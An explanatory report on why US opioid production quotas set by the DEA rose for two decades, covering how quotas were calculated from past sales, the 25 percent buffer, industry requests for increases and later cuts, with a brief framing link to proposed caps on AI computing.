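# US production quotas for opioids: why a legal limit on supply kept rising, and whether caps on AI computing would too

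## The legal limit on opioid production and how far it rose

The United States limits by law how much of each prescription opioid its drug companies may make in a year. Opioids, such as oxycodone, hydrocodone and fentanyl, are painkillers that act on the body as morphine does. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) sets a yearly maximum for each drug by weight, called the aggregate production quota, and publishes it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The quota for oxycodone rose from 3,520 kilograms in 1993 to 153,750 kilograms in 2013, and over the same two decades addiction to prescription painkillers grew into a national crisis. A cap on the total computing power used for artificial intelligence would also be a legal limit on supply, so the history of the opioid quotas is of some interest outside drug policy.

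### The Controlled Substances Act

The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 sorts drugs into five schedules according to their medical use and potential for abuse. Schedule I drugs, such as heroin, have no accepted medical use. Schedule II drugs have a high potential for abuse, but doctors may prescribe them. They include the opioids oxycodone, hydrocodone, morphine and fentanyl, and stimulants such as amphetamine. Production quotas apply to these two schedules and to a few chemicals, such as pseudoephedrine, that can be used to make illegal drugs.

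The Act also created a closed chain of distribution. Every importer, manufacturer, distributor, pharmacy and prescriber that handles controlled drugs must register with DEA, unless the law exempts it. A legal oxycodone tablet should pass only between registered parties until a pharmacy gives it to a patient with a valid prescription. DEA had about 1.7 million registrants in the late 2010s, but only about 1,400 of them were manufacturers and distributors, according to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Regulatory and Enforcement Efforts to Control* (2019).

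Diversion occurs when legally made drugs go to people or uses the law does not allow. It happens through theft, forged prescriptions, doctors who prescribe far too much, and patients who go from doctor to doctor until one prescribes what they want. In a letter to DEA with six other states, the West Virginia Attorney General's office (2019) attributed roughly a third of the state's fatal overdoses in 2016 to diverted drugs.

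Most of these leaks are at the wide end of the chain, far from the factory. A production quota can only reduce them indirectly, by leaving less of the drug to leak. When patients blamed DEA for untreated pain, the agency pointed out in *Established Aggregate Production Quotas for Schedule I and II Controlled Substances* (2026) that its regulations do not restrict the amount or type of medicine a licensed practitioner may prescribe. The quotas also do not limit how much a pharmacy may order.

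### What the quotas limit

The legal standard is in section 306 of the Act (21 U.S.C. 826). Each quota must cover what DEA expects the country to need for medicine, science, research and industry, as well as lawful exports and reserve stocks. "Legitimate need" is shorthand for this list. The section assigns the job of setting quotas to the Attorney General, who has delegated it to the head of DEA. Treaties also underlie the statute. DEA's *Controlled Substances; Established 1993 Aggregate Production Quotas* (1994) describes the quotas as mandated both by law and "by international commitments of the United States".

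The standard contains no fixed number. The lawful quota rises with DEA's estimate of legitimate need, so it depends heavily on how the agency makes that estimate.

Three kinds of quota work together:

- The **aggregate production quota** is the yearly maximum of one substance that all US manufacturers together may make.
- A **manufacturing quota** is one company's share of that total, for making the active ingredient.
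- A **procurement quota** is the amount of an active ingredient that one company may obtain in order to turn it into pills, injections or other products.

Suppose a chemical company makes oxycodone powder and sells it to a firm that presses tablets. The chemical company may make no more than its manufacturing quota, and the tablet firm may buy no more than its procurement quota. The manufacturing quotas of all the powder makers together may not exceed the aggregate production quota. DEA therefore limits individual firms as well as the national total.

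The law sets aggregate quotas by weight of the drug rather than number of pills. A kilogram of oxycodone makes roughly 100,000 tablets of 10 milligrams or 12,500 tablets of 80 milligrams, and both count equally toward the aggregate quota. Congress has since allowed DEA to set quotas by dosage form where that would help prevent overproduction, shortage or diversion. DEA does this for individual companies but still sets one national quota per substance.

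The published lists also split some drugs into an amount "for sale" and an amount "for conversion" into a different controlled drug. Codeine made for conversion can become hydrocodone, so adding up all the lines counts some material twice. The oxycodone figures below are for the drug made for sale.

For 2026, DEA's list of quotas allowed about 50 tonnes of oxycodone and 150 grams of heroin. The agency issues a new list every year and can raise the quotas for some drugs while lowering them for others. Angell (2026), in *DEA Boosts Psychedelic Production Quotas For 2027 While Previewing Separate Marijuana Proposal*, reported in November that the agency wanted large increases for certain psychedelics in 2027.

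A cap is binding only if it stops production or use that would otherwise take place. If companies would have made 100 tonnes without a cap, a cap of 80 tonnes is binding and a cap of 150 tonnes is slack.

The national hydrocodone quota for 2014 was 99,625 kilograms, according to DEA's *Aggregate Production Quota History for Selected Substances*. Commercial sales data in the same set of DEA papers add up to about 54,000 kilograms. The comparison is rough because the quota also had to cover exports, research and stocks, but the gap is so large that the national quota is unlikely to have limited any company's production. A company could still have been limited by its own manufacturing or procurement quota.

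### The quotas from 1993 to 2026

| Year | Oxycodone quota (kg) | Multiple of the 1993 quota |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1993 | 3,520 | 1.0 |
| 2002 | 34,482 | 9.8 |
| 2005 | 50,490 | 14.3 |
| 2008 | 70,000 | 19.9 |
| 2010 | 105,500 | 30.0 |
| 2011 | 98,000 | 27.8 |
| 2012 | 105,200 | 29.9 |
| 2013 | 153,750 | 43.7 |
| 2014 | 149,375 | 42.4 |
| 2015 | 141,375 | 40.2 |
| 2016 | 139,150 | 39.5 |
| 2017 | 101,500 | 28.8 |
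| 2018 | 95,692 | 27.2 |
| 2026 (initial) | 50,238 | 14.3 |

The 1993 figure comes from DEA's notice of January 1994, and the figures for 2005 to 2012 come from its *Aggregate Production Quota History for Selected Substances*. The figures for 2002 and for 2013 to 2018 come from the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General. The last row comes from DEA's order of January 2026, and the agency may still adjust a quota after the year has begun.

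From 1993 to 2015, the oxycodone quota grew at a compound annual rate of about 18 percent, fast enough to double roughly every four years. It grew fastest between 1993 and 2002, when it rose almost tenfold, or about 29 percent a year. From 2002 to 2013 it grew by about 14.6 percent a year, so figures that start in 2002 leave out the fastest growth.

Another reason to be careful with 2002 as a starting point is that DEA was unusually restrictive that year. It was trying to contain abuse of OxyContin, Purdue Pharma's slow-release oxycodone tablet, and gave Purdue a smaller procurement quota than the company had requested. It also held down the aggregate production quota.

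People often misstate the size of the later rise. The 2013 quota was 446 percent *of* the 2002 quota, an increase of 346 percent. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General revised its review to make this clear, since "over 400 percent of" is easy to misread as "up by over 400 percent". The West Virginia Attorney General's office wrote of "400% increases" when it cited the review that October.

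Quotas for other opioids also rose steeply. *Durbin, Senators Urge DEA To Lower Opioid Quotas* (2017), from Senator Dick Durbin's office, reports that between 1993 and 2015 quotas grew 39-fold for oxycodone, 12-fold for hydrocodone, 23-fold for hydromorphone (a strong relative of morphine) and 25-fold for fentanyl. The last three increases average roughly 12, 15 and 16 percent a year.

The figure of 39 for oxycodone differs slightly from the table, where the 2015 quota is 40 times the 1993 quota. DEA's quota history lists 137,500 kilograms for 2015, which gives 39, while the Inspector General's review lists 141,375. The difference is under 3 percent and may be due to a revision during the year. DEA revised its 1993 quotas, for example, in October 1993 and did not make them final until January 1994.

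The oxycodone quota fell by 7 percent in 2011, then rose by 46 percent between 2012 and 2013, the largest one-year rise for which the table has figures. Three small reductions followed. The first large cut, of 27 percent, was for 2017. DEA (2016) cited falling prescriptions when it announced the cut, and it reduced the hydrocodone quota by even more, 34 percent.

More cuts followed. Anson (2026), in *DEA Cuts Oxycodone Supply, But Raises Production of Morphine in Surprise Move*, reported that the 2026 oxycodone quota is over 6 percent below the 2025 quota. The 2026 quota is about two-thirds below the peak and close to the 2005 level, but still 14 times the 1993 quota.

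The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General found that DEA "was slow to respond" to the rise in opioid abuse and authorized substantially larger amounts of opioids from 2003 to 2013, while deaths were climbing. DEA did not significantly reduce the oxycodone quota until 2017. The office also gave evidence that the rules had not prevented DEA from acting sooner. The regulations already let the head of the agency consider "any relevant factor" in setting a quota, and the acting head, Chuck Rosenberg, made the 2017 cut under those rules.

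### Prescriptions and deaths in the same years

US pharmacies dispensed 76 million prescriptions for opioid painkillers in 1991 and more than 245 million in 2014, according to Senator Dick Durbin's office. Prescriptions slightly more than tripled, a far smaller rise than that of the oxycodone quota. The two measures differ because the prescription figures include all opioid painkillers, whatever their strength and however many pills were prescribed, while the quota is set by weight for a single drug that started from a low base.

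Part of oxycodone's growth came from OxyContin, which Purdue launched in 1996 and marketed largely for chronic pain. OxyContin prescriptions for pain unrelated to cancer rose from about 670,000 in 1997 to about 6.2 million in 2002.

The West Virginia Attorney General's office pointed out that the proportion of Americans with an opioid prescription fell between 2008 and 2014, while the oxycodone quota more than doubled. Larger doses for fewer patients could explain some of this difference, but the quota may also have risen well beyond what pharmacies were dispensing.

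Deaths from opioid overdoses rose from nearly 3 per 100,000 people in 2000 to 15 per 100,000 in 2017. In the first decade, the increase was mainly in deaths from commonly prescribed opioids, including oxycodone and hydrocodone, whose quotas rose over the same period. Heroin deaths began to climb sharply around 2010, and from about 2013 deaths from fentanyl and other synthetic opioids grew fastest. Most of that fentanyl came from illegal laboratories, which no DEA quota covered. The fentanyl quota, which rose 25-fold, covers the legal medicine that hospitals and pharmacies supply.

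The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General wrongly reported that the overall opioid death rate grew 71 percent a year from 2013 to 2017. That figure applies to deaths from synthetic opioids other than methadone, a group dominated by fentanyl. At that pace, the overall rate would have grown more than eightfold in four years, but in the review's own figures it rose about fivefold in seventeen years.

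The timing does not establish that higher quotas caused the deaths, though Senator Dick Durbin's office came close to saying so when it listed the quota increases and wrote that prescriptions had soared "as a result". A quota permits production but does not oblige any doctor to prescribe or any company to sell. Rising sales could also have led DEA to raise the quotas, or marketing could have pushed up both. A presidential commission on the opioid crisis blamed marketing in one case, attributing a tenfold rise in oxycodone prescriptions for moderate to severe noncancer pain to "aggressive promotion" of a single brand between 1997 and 2002.

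The oxycodone quota fell by a third between 2013 and 2017, but opioid deaths kept rising, from more than 33,000 in 2015 to 47,600 in 2017. Earlier quotas may still have contributed to those deaths. Nearly 80 percent of the people who began abusing illicit opioids in the 2000s had started with a prescription opioid, according to national survey research that the Inspector General's office cited. A comparison of yearly totals would not show whether pills that companies made legally in 2005 contributed to a heroin or fentanyl death ten years later.

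However many of the deaths the quotas caused, DEA legally limited oxycodone production in every one of these years and could set each manufacturer's part of the total. A limit that an agency resets every year can restrain supply only if the agency at some point declines to raise it. DEA kept raising the oxycodone limit for most of two decades, partly because of how it estimated need.

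## How each year's quota is calculated, and why it followed sales

DEA has no direct measure of how much oxycodone the country needs. It estimates the need each year, mainly from what companies have sold and pharmacies have dispensed, and adds allowances for exports, research and stocks.

### From application to final order

Companies apply for each year's quota in the spring of the year before. For 2012, a tablet maker that wanted oxycodone powder had to apply for a procurement quota by April 1, 2011, and a chemical company that wanted to make the powder had to apply for a manufacturing quota by May 1. These deadlines appear in *Drug Shortages* (2015), an audit of the quota system by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress. Each company states how much it wants and which products it will make, and DEA's electronic system adds the quotas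 that the company received in the previous two years.

DEA received more than 3,000 applications in 2012, and in 2014 its quota unit had about ten people. Officials told GAO that they had to contact companies about missing or unclear information in roughly half of the applications.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, sends DEA an estimate of the country's medical, scientific and reserve-stock needs. Marta Sokolowska, an FDA official, described the method at a public meeting in August 2025 (transcript in Reagan-Udall Foundation, *Demand Forecasting for Controlled Substances*, 2025). FDA looks at what pharmacies dispensed in past years, allows for policy changes that might alter the need, and projects forward. Ideally, Sokolowska said, it would ask every prescriber in the country how much they needed.

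DEA compares this estimate with several other sources. It buys figures on retail prescriptions from IQVIA, a data company formerly called IMS Health. Its own database, the Automation of Reports and Consolidated Orders System (ARCOS), records the shipments of controlled drugs that manufacturers and distributors report. Companies also tell DEA what they have produced, sold, exported and kept in stock, and FDA tells it which drugs are entering or leaving the market. DEA told GAO that it also considered data on diversion, such as drugs seized in criminal cases.

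These sources often disagree. DEA officials said that ARCOS was unreliable in many cases and could contradict the sales figures in a company's application, and that the best source varied by drug and company. The agency had no written method for resolving such conflicts, so staff used their own judgment. The deputy assistant administrator for diversion control reviewed and authorized every decision. GAO thought it unreasonable to expect consistent results from that arrangement.

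DEA next publishes a proposed quota for each drug in the Federal Register. Its regulations set a deadline of May 1, which the agency missed every year from 2001 to 2014, by about five months on average. Anyone may comment on the proposal, and the head of DEA can choose to hold a public hearing. After considering the comments, DEA publishes a final order.

DEA published its proposed 2026 quotas on November 28, 2025 and took comments until December 15. It received 5,044 comments, many from patients with chronic pain. Its order took effect on January 5, 2026, after the year it covered had begun. Angell reported the proposed 2027 quotas on November 9, 2026, so that cycle is running slightly earlier.

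DEA divides the total among companies only after the final order. The rule is explicit for ephedrine and two similar chemicals. *§ 1315.23 Procedure for fixing individual manufacturing quotas*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), gives an existing manufacturer 100 percent of its estimated "net disposal" for the coming year, roughly what it will sell or use up, adjusted for its stocks. A company that expects to sell more therefore starts with a claim to a larger quota.

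DEA may raise or lower the aggregate quota at any time during the year under *§ 1303.13 Adjustments of aggregate production quotas* (eCFR), and it usually makes one general revision a year. Before 2018, the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) required DEA to consider whether a rise in demand was temporary or lasting, and whether existing stocks could meet it. A company can also apply for a larger manufacturing quota at any point in the year under the statute, as reproduced by OpenJurist. DEA took 58 days on average to answer such requests in 2011 and 2012.

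General revisions often come late. DEA (2024) published its final adjustments to the 2024 quotas on December 17, 2024, after proposing them in September. Angell's (2026) report on the 2026 changes, *DEA Adjusts Cannabis-Related And Psychedelic Drug Production Quotas For 2026*, is dated November 24. Extra quota is of little use to a factory in the last weeks of December, because companies cannot carry unused quota into the next year, though they may keep material they have already made.

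GAO's *Controlled Substance Quotas* (1995) reported that DEA set Schedule II quotas by analyzing past sales, inventory, anticipated need and market trends, and that it revised many quotas each year. DEA was therefore already using this approach when the oxycodone quota began its long rise.

### The five factors and "net disposal"

Until 2018, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Section 1303.11 Aggregate production quotas* required the head of DEA to consider five factors when setting a national quota:

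1. total net disposal of the drug by all manufacturers in the current year and the two years before;
2. trends in the national rate of net disposal;
3. stocks of the drug and of anything made from it, and whether those stocks were growing;
4. projected demand, as shown by the procurement quotas that companies had requested;
5. other factors affecting the country's needs and lawful exports that the head of DEA found relevant, such as changes in accepted medical use, the supply of raw materials, strikes, floods and fires.

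The first two factors are based on past sales, the third on stocks, and the fourth on the companies' own requests. Only the fifth, which DEA described as a "catchall", let the agency consider whether the sales were medically justified, and none of its examples concerned addiction or diversion. DEA did not add diversion to the list of factors until 2018.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Section 1300.01 Definitions relating to controlled substances* defines a company's net disposal of a drug as the amount it distributes to others, turns into a different substance, or otherwise disposes of, minus what buyers return and what it sells to other makers of the same drug. Sales to another maker still count if the buyer will convert the drug into something else or turn it into pills or other finished medicines.

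Suppose a manufacturer distributes 1,000 kilograms of oxycodone in a year, including 100 kilograms to a rival manufacturer that will resell it as powder. The first manufacturer converts another 80 kilograms into a different drug and destroys 20. Buyers return 50. Its net disposal is 1,000 + 80 + 20 − 50 − 100, or 950 kilograms. Subtracting the sale to the rival prevents double counting, since the rival's figures will include the same 100 kilograms when it resells them.

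The definition is a sensible way to track material through factories, but it does not measure patients' use of the drug. A kilogram counts once the manufacturer ships it, whether the tablets go to a cancer ward or to a clinic that sells prescriptions for cash.

### The calculation as a sum

The legal standard can be written as a sum:

**quota = expected domestic sales + exports + research and industrial use + change in reserve stocks + any buffer**

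The first term is the largest for a widely prescribed drug. The law requires this term to be an estimate of medical need, but DEA used sales as a stand-in.

The inventory a manufacturer could hold also depended on its sales. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Section 1303.24 Inventory allowance*, its quota could include enough to maintain an inventory equal to 50 percent of its average net disposal for the current and previous years. For example, a company that sold 80 kilograms last year and expects to sell 120 this year averages 100, so it may hold 50. If it has only 30 in stock, its next quota can include 20 kilograms on top of expected sales.

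Under the same rule, if a company's inventory rose above 65 percent of its estimated net disposal for the year, its quota was automatically suspended until the inventory fell below 60 percent, though DEA could make exceptions. A company that had used its whole quota could ask for more if its inventory was below 40 percent. The suspension stopped companies from stockpiling powder they could not sell, but it did not limit production of powder that sold quickly. DEA (2023) later reduced the basic allowance from 50 to 40 percent.

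From 2013 to 2016, DEA also added a separate buffer to every Schedule II quota, equal to 25 percent of estimated domestic medical, scientific and research needs, in case a natural disaster or other emergency disrupted production. DEA classed the buffer as part of the country's reserve stocks, but no company had to make or store the extra amount. The buffer allowed more production, and companies still needed individual quotas before they could use it.

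A quota can be well above sales even if no one makes a mistake. Suppose expected domestic sales are 100, exports 5, research use 2 and the increase in stocks 6, for a subtotal of 113. A 25 percent buffer on domestic needs of 102 (sales plus research use) adds 25.5, which brings the quota to 138.5.

The 25 percent buffer added to domestic need explains much of the 46 percent jump in the oxycodone quota between 2012 and 2013. If the buffer had applied to everything in the 2013 quota, it would have added 30,750 kilograms, or 63 percent of the increase. It added somewhat less because it did not apply to exports or ordinary stocks. Without the buffer, the 2013 quota would still have been at least 123,000 kilograms, 17 percent more than in 2012.

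DEA (2016) proposed to drop the buffer starting in 2017. After reviewing quota applications and drug shortage lists, the agency concluded that the buffer was unnecessary and that existing legal powers were enough for an emergency. Removing a full 25 percent buffer lowers a quota by 20 percent, so this change accounts for up to 20 percentage points of the 27 percent cut in the oxycodone quota that year.

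### Prescriptions as a measure of need

The whole calculation rests on an assumption DEA stated when it announced the 2017 quotas, that demand for opioid medicines is "represented by prescriptions written by DEA-registered practitioners". This is a reasonable shortcut for most drugs, because a doctor has examined the patient and the agency has no better way to judge what several hundred million people need.

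Basing quotas on past sales fails when the prescriptions themselves are the problem. If a doctor sells oxycodone prescriptions to anyone with cash, the pharmacy that fills them orders more tablets from its distributor, which orders more from the manufacturer. The prescriptions appear in the retail data that DEA buys, and the shipments appear in ARCOS. The manufacturer reports higher net disposal and can point to its sales when it asks for a larger procurement quota. FDA's estimate also rises, because it starts from past dispensing.

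DEA could then find greater need in four or five sources, but all of them reflected the same sales, so their agreement would not be independent confirmation. A fraudulent prescription filled this year therefore helped to raise next year's legal limit, as did a legitimate prescription for 60 tablets after a minor operation when ten would have been enough.

Florida had an extreme version of this problem. Around 2010 the state was notorious for "pill mills", clinics that prescribed opioids with little or no examination and often sold the pills on the spot. *Dynamic Changes in the Distribution of Hydrocodone and Oxycodone in Florida* tracked shipments into the state with ARCOS data. Oxycodone distribution rose by 215 percent from 2006 to 2010, then fell by 69 percent by 2014, to slightly below its 2006 level. The share sent directly to practitioners, rather than to pharmacies or hospitals, rose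 from under 3 percent in 2006 to 10.9 percent in 2009, then dropped to nearly zero by 2011.

Floridians' need for pain relief is unlikely to have tripled in four years and then returned to its old level in the next four. Yet DEA counted those sales in the national net disposal it used to calculate how much oxycodone the country needed.

GAO found that DEA had some information about diversion. But seizures include only the pills that police caught. To work out how many kilograms to subtract from national sales, DEA would have had to estimate how much the police missed. The regulations did not require such an estimate until 2018.

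### What a sales-based rule does over time

A simplified model shows how this method behaves from year to year. In the model, demand means everything buyers would purchase without a cap, including drugs for misuse. Demand and sales both start at 100, and each later quota is the previous year's sales plus a margin. Demand grows by 14.6 percent a year, the rate at which the oxycodone quota grew from 2002 to 2013. The other numbers are invented.

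| Year | Demand | Quota with 25% margin | Quota with no margin | Quota with no margin and 5% unused each year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 114.6 | 125.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 2 | 131.3 | 143.3 | 100.0 | 95.0 |
| 3 | 150.5 | 164.2 | 100.0 | 90.3 |
| 4 | 172.5 | 188.1 | 100.0 | 85.7 |

With a 25 percent margin, the first quota is 125. Demand is only 114.6, so companies sell all that buyers want. The next quota is 114.6 plus 25 percent, or 143.3, and demand is 131.3. After ten years the quota reaches 426. It stays about 9 percent above demand every year, so production is the same as it would be without a cap.

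This calculation counts fraudulent sales as medical need. If 10 of the first 100 units went to people with no medical need, a quota based on an accurate estimate of need would be 112.5 units. The sales-based rule sets it at 125, so each fraudulent unit raises the limit by 1.25 units.

Without the margin, the first quota would be 100. Demand is 114.6, but companies could sell only 100, so recorded sales would stay at 100 and the next quota would be 100 again. Demand would keep growing without any increase in recorded sales.

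The result is worse if some of the quota goes unused. A factory may break down, or one company may hold quota it cannot use while another has customers waiting. If companies sell only 95 of the permitted 100, the next quota is 95. If another 5 percent goes unused, the following quota is 90.3, although demand has by then passed 150. In this case, a margin of about 5.3 percent would stop the decline.

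If the margin is larger than the yearly growth in demand, the cap therefore rises with demand and restricts nothing. If the margin is smaller, the cap eventually limits sales, and from then on sales reflect the cap itself. The rule includes no figure for how much of the drug patients ought to receive.

The sales data are also old by the time the medicine reaches the market. Amar Bhat of the Reagan-Udall Foundation explained that FDA's estimate in the summer of 2025 would have used sales from 2024 and earlier. DEA would use that estimate to set quotas in the autumn, and because manufacturers need nine to twelve months to obtain materials and make the medicine, it would not reach the market until 2027. In the model, a quota based on sales from two years earlier would be 125 in year 2, when demand was 131.3, so the cap would bind even with the 25 percent margin.

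DEA's actual method was more flexible than the model. The 25 percent buffer began only in 2013, but the oxycodone quota grew fastest in the 1990s, when the older rules already allowed some margin. An official who projected the existing trend would expect sales of 114.6 instead of 100. The permitted inventory would also grow with sales, adding about 6 under the 50 percent rule, for a quota of roughly 121 without the buffer. If that proved too low, DEA could raise the quota during the year.

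The downward version of the problem has become a common complaint since the quotas tightened. Wosińska and Graham argued in *Comments on DEA's proposed rule on manufacturing and procurement quotas* (2026) that when a cap binds, past sales reflect the cap instead of true demand, so each year's shortfall is built into the next year's baseline. Bhat made the same point about shortages, noting that a pharmacy cannot dispense what it does not have. Bhat added that quotas can in practice grow a little from year to year, so the fall need not be as steady as in the table.

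Total sales can fall short of the national limit while buyers are still waiting, because the remaining quota may be held by suppliers other than their own. Bill Grubb of Noramco, which makes active ingredients, gave an example at the foundation's meeting, though he had an obvious interest in a larger quota. He said DEA had not granted the company its 2025 quota for lisdexamfetamine, a stimulant, until February 21. Production takes 55 days, and customers got nothing until May. Noramco asked for more quota in June, but DEA refused because, according to Grubb, it had already given the rest of the national quota to other suppliers. Noramco's customers had permission to buy the ingredient but could not get it from Noramco.

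DEA denies that it relies too heavily on past data. In its order for 2026, it said that it also uses FDA's projections, current sales reports from manufacturers, and information on new products, shortages and clinical trials. It has asked companies to report to ARCOS every month instead of every quarter. Fresher data would shorten the delay, but it would not show how much demand a binding cap had prevented or which prescriptions were good and which were bad.

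### Quotas and the amounts actually distributed

If the quotas simply followed sales, oxycodone shipments and the oxycodone quota should have risen and fallen together, perhaps a year or two apart. *Declining but Pronounced State-Level Disparities in Prescription Opioid Distribution* (Madera, Ruffino and colleagues, 2024) compared DEA quotas with ARCOS shipments to pharmacies, hospitals and practitioners from 2010 to 2019. It converted amounts of ten opioids into the equivalent amount of morphine, because a gram of fentanyl is far stronger than a gram of codeine.

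Madera and colleagues found that oxycodone distribution peaked in 2010, when the quota was 105,500 kilograms. Distribution was lower in 2013, but DEA's quota that year was 46 percent higher than in 2010. Across all ten drugs, distribution peaked in 2011, but the combined quotas rose by 60 percent between 2010 and 2013 and stayed near that level until 2016. They concluded that the quotas had little or no effect on distribution and were not based on a systematic evaluation of medical need.

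They also reported that the oxycodone quota increased from 2013 to 2016 while distribution fell every year. But according to the Inspector General's figures, the quota fell by about 9 percent over those years. It was still 32 percent higher in 2016 than in 2010, after years of falling shipments, so they were right that the quota was out of step with distribution.

The paper's most striking figure, that total quotas were about three times higher than distribution, needs more caution. The paper gives the combined 2013 quotas as 87.6 tonnes of morphine equivalent, but the oxycodone quota alone was 153.75 tonnes, or about 231 tonnes of morphine equivalent using the paper's own conversion factor of 1.5. The distribution figures are also inconsistent. A national average of 284 milligrams per person in 2011 implies roughly 90 tonnes, while the paper's total is 23.2 tonnes. If the figures are off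 by the same factor every year, the trends are still reliable, but the ratio of quotas to distribution is reliable only if both series are off by the same factor.

In a rough comparison by weight, the 2014 hydrocodone quota exceeded commercial sales by about 45,600 kilograms. A 25 percent buffer on those sales would explain 13,500 kilograms of the excess. Exports, research, additional stocks and overestimation would have to explain the remaining 32,000 kilograms or so.

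Exports and stocks also explain part of the gap in the ten-drug comparison. Madera and colleagues left out methadone that treatment programs gave to people with addiction, although the methadone quota had to cover it.

Conversion into other drugs accounts for much of the quota for some opioids but very little of it for oxycodone. For 2017, DEA proposed quotas of 22,300 kilograms of oxymorphone for conversion and 4,200 for sale. For oxycodone, it proposed 2,610 for conversion and 108,510 for sale. The "for sale" quota is the one to compare with shipments, but conversion can explain little of the gap between oxycodone's quota and its shipments.

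The data support only part of the claim that quotas followed sales. The oxycodone limit rose with sales for almost two decades but did not fall when shipments declined after 2010. The buffer accounts for much of the 2013 increase but not all of it, and a rule based strictly on past sales would have produced a lower quota. DEA must have given weight to something else, such as exports, stocks or the companies' forecasts of their own growth. DEA was required to consider those forecasts, and the companies pressed them on the agency in letters and meetings.

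### The argument that a quota can only follow prescribing

Joseph Rannazzisi, a former deputy assistant administrator of DEA's diversion control division, thinks critics expect too much of quotas. He told Pharmacy Careers, in an interview for *Debunking the Myths of Controlled Substance Quotas* (2018), that prescribing determines most of the quota, so the only real way to reduce it is to change what doctors prescribe.

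Rannazzisi asked readers to imagine a 20 percent cut in the quota for one drug. Doctors would not write 20 percent fewer prescriptions, so the same patients would compete for a smaller supply. Some would have a genuine need, some would have been prescribed more than they needed, and some would intend to misuse the drug. If 70 of every 100 units served real need, an evenly spread cut of 20 would take 14 units from legitimate patients and 6 from everyone else. DEA would then have broken its legal duty to provide for medical need.

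Rannazzisi gave hydrocodone as an example of a better method. In 2014 DEA moved combination products containing the drug into Schedule II, so doctors could no longer telephone in routine prescriptions or authorize refills. Prescriptions fell by 22 percent in the first year, and the quota came down within two years. DEA set the 2017 hydrocodone quota at 66 percent of the previous year's. If ending the buffer took it to 80 percent, the further cut from that level was about 17 percent, fairly close to the fall in prescriptions.

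Rannazzisi was defending a system that the division had run, and according to GAO, whoever held Rannazzisi's former job approved every quota decision. But the point about patients is serious. A national quota limits the total kilograms produced, and it doesn't help a pharmacist decide which customer should go without.

DEA held down the oxycodone quota in 2002 because of OxyContin abuse, and it ended the 25 percent buffer by an administrative decision. Both actions make it harder to accept the claim that a quota can fall only when prescriptions do.

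DEA could probably have cut the national quotas substantially after 2010 without causing a shortage, because they were so far above what companies were shipping. But cutting only that excess would not have kept any pills from pill mills. To reduce diversion, the quota had to fall below total sales, and Rannazzisi's objection applies in full to a cut that deep unless DEA, doctors or pharmacists can direct the shortage toward improper prescriptions.

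Wosinska, in *Fixing the controlled substance quota system*, argues for moving the job of setting quotas from DEA to FDA, which has more medical expertise. FDA would still have to find a better measure of need than the one it now sends to DEA, because that measure also starts with what pharmacies dispensed in the past.

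## Who asked for higher quotas, and why DEA agreed

Drug companies asked DEA for higher quotas every year from 2009 to 2014, and almost no one asked for lower ones. *DEA's Failure to Combat Diversion Cost Lives*, an investigation by the West Virginia Attorney General's Office (2020), gives the fullest account of these requests. The office obtained DEA's files through two Freedom of Information Act requests.

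The office was not neutral. It had sued DEA over the quotas in December 2017, after the agency failed to answer requests for documents. It dropped the case once DEA had changed its quota rules, on condition that the agency release the files. The West Virginia Record's *Morrisey announces new opioid lawsuits, releases findings from DEA investigation* reports that the office was also suing companies that sold opioids, and that it published the findings along with a new round of lawsuits. Most of the figures come from federal documents, but some of the office's percentages are wrong, and its interpretation is that of a party that had sued DEA.

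In June 2017 the office asked for every communication urging DEA to raise or lower an opioid quota for 2010 to 2016, along with DEA's correspondence with other agencies about those quotas, and received 1,566 pages. In March 2019 it asked for all documents showing how DEA had accounted for diversion in the same quotas. DEA released 637 pages and withheld 178.

### What the companies wrote

In a 2019 letter to DEA, the West Virginia Attorney General's office listed the companies that had used public comments on proposed quotas to ask for higher ones.

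| DEA's notice | Quotas under discussion | Companies | Increases sought |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| October 2009 | 2009, revised | 7 | 18 |
| September 2010 | 2010, revised | 14 | 28 |
| December 2011 | 2011, revised | 6 | 22 |
| September 2012 | 2012, revised | 9 | 25 |
| August 2013 | 2013, revised | 6 | 30 |
| September 2014 | 2015, initial | 5 | 32 |

The list leaves out some rounds, such as December 2010, when DEA reported seven responses about 31 substances. The counts include stimulants and chemical intermediates as well as opioids, and they don't show how much more each company wanted. In the 2009 round, DEA named all 18 quotas that companies had called insufficient, including those for oxycodone, hydrocodone, hydromorphone and fentanyl.

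The letters were short, and DEA blacked out the companies' names before releasing them. A typical letter repeated the legal standard, named a drug and asked for a larger quota so that the country would have an adequate supply. The most common reason was "customer demand". The West Virginia office described no letters that mentioned diversion or offered evidence that the growing sales were going to patients who needed the drug.

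DEA staff then wrote summaries for their superiors that recommended increases, often giving "an increase in sales" as the reason. For 2013, every Schedule II quota was already due to rise by 25 percent to create an emergency reserve, but in one summary staff justified an even larger increase by citing "sales data as provided by the manufacturer".

DEA seems to have had more than the manufacturers' bare assertions to go on, although the West Virginia Attorney General's Office concluded otherwise. The office's own index of the files lists tables of company sales, stocks and projected exports; commercial data on individual manufacturers' sales; and seven pages of sales and purchase orders connected with requests for more hydromorphone in 2012. The sales were probably real in most cases, but no one checked whether they met a medical need.

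An appendix to the investigation shows the quotas DEA proposed and those it adopted after hearing from the companies, for oxycodone, hydrocodone, hydromorphone and oxymorphone from 2010 to 2015. DEA set each drug's quota before the year began and revised it later, which makes 48 decisions in all. The final quota was higher than the proposal in 15 of them and the same in the other 33.

One of the largest of these increases was for hydrocodone. In July 2012 DEA proposed a 2012 hydrocodone quota of 63,000 kilograms. Nine companies then asked for increases in 25 quotas, and in September DEA's *Controlled Substances* (2012) set the hydrocodone quota at 79,700 kilograms, 27 percent above the proposal. The 2013 quota was 99,625 kilograms, exactly 125 percent of that, and DEA kept it there through 2015. With the extra 25 percent, the 16,700 kilograms added after the comment period accounted for nearly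 20,900 kilograms of the quota in each of those later years.

The timing does not prove that the letters caused the increase, since DEA could also have received newer sales data that summer. Companies also did not always get what they asked for. In December 2011, after six companies had asked for increases, including one for oxycodone, DEA (2011) kept the oxycodone quota at the proposed 98,000 kilograms, 7 percent below the year before.

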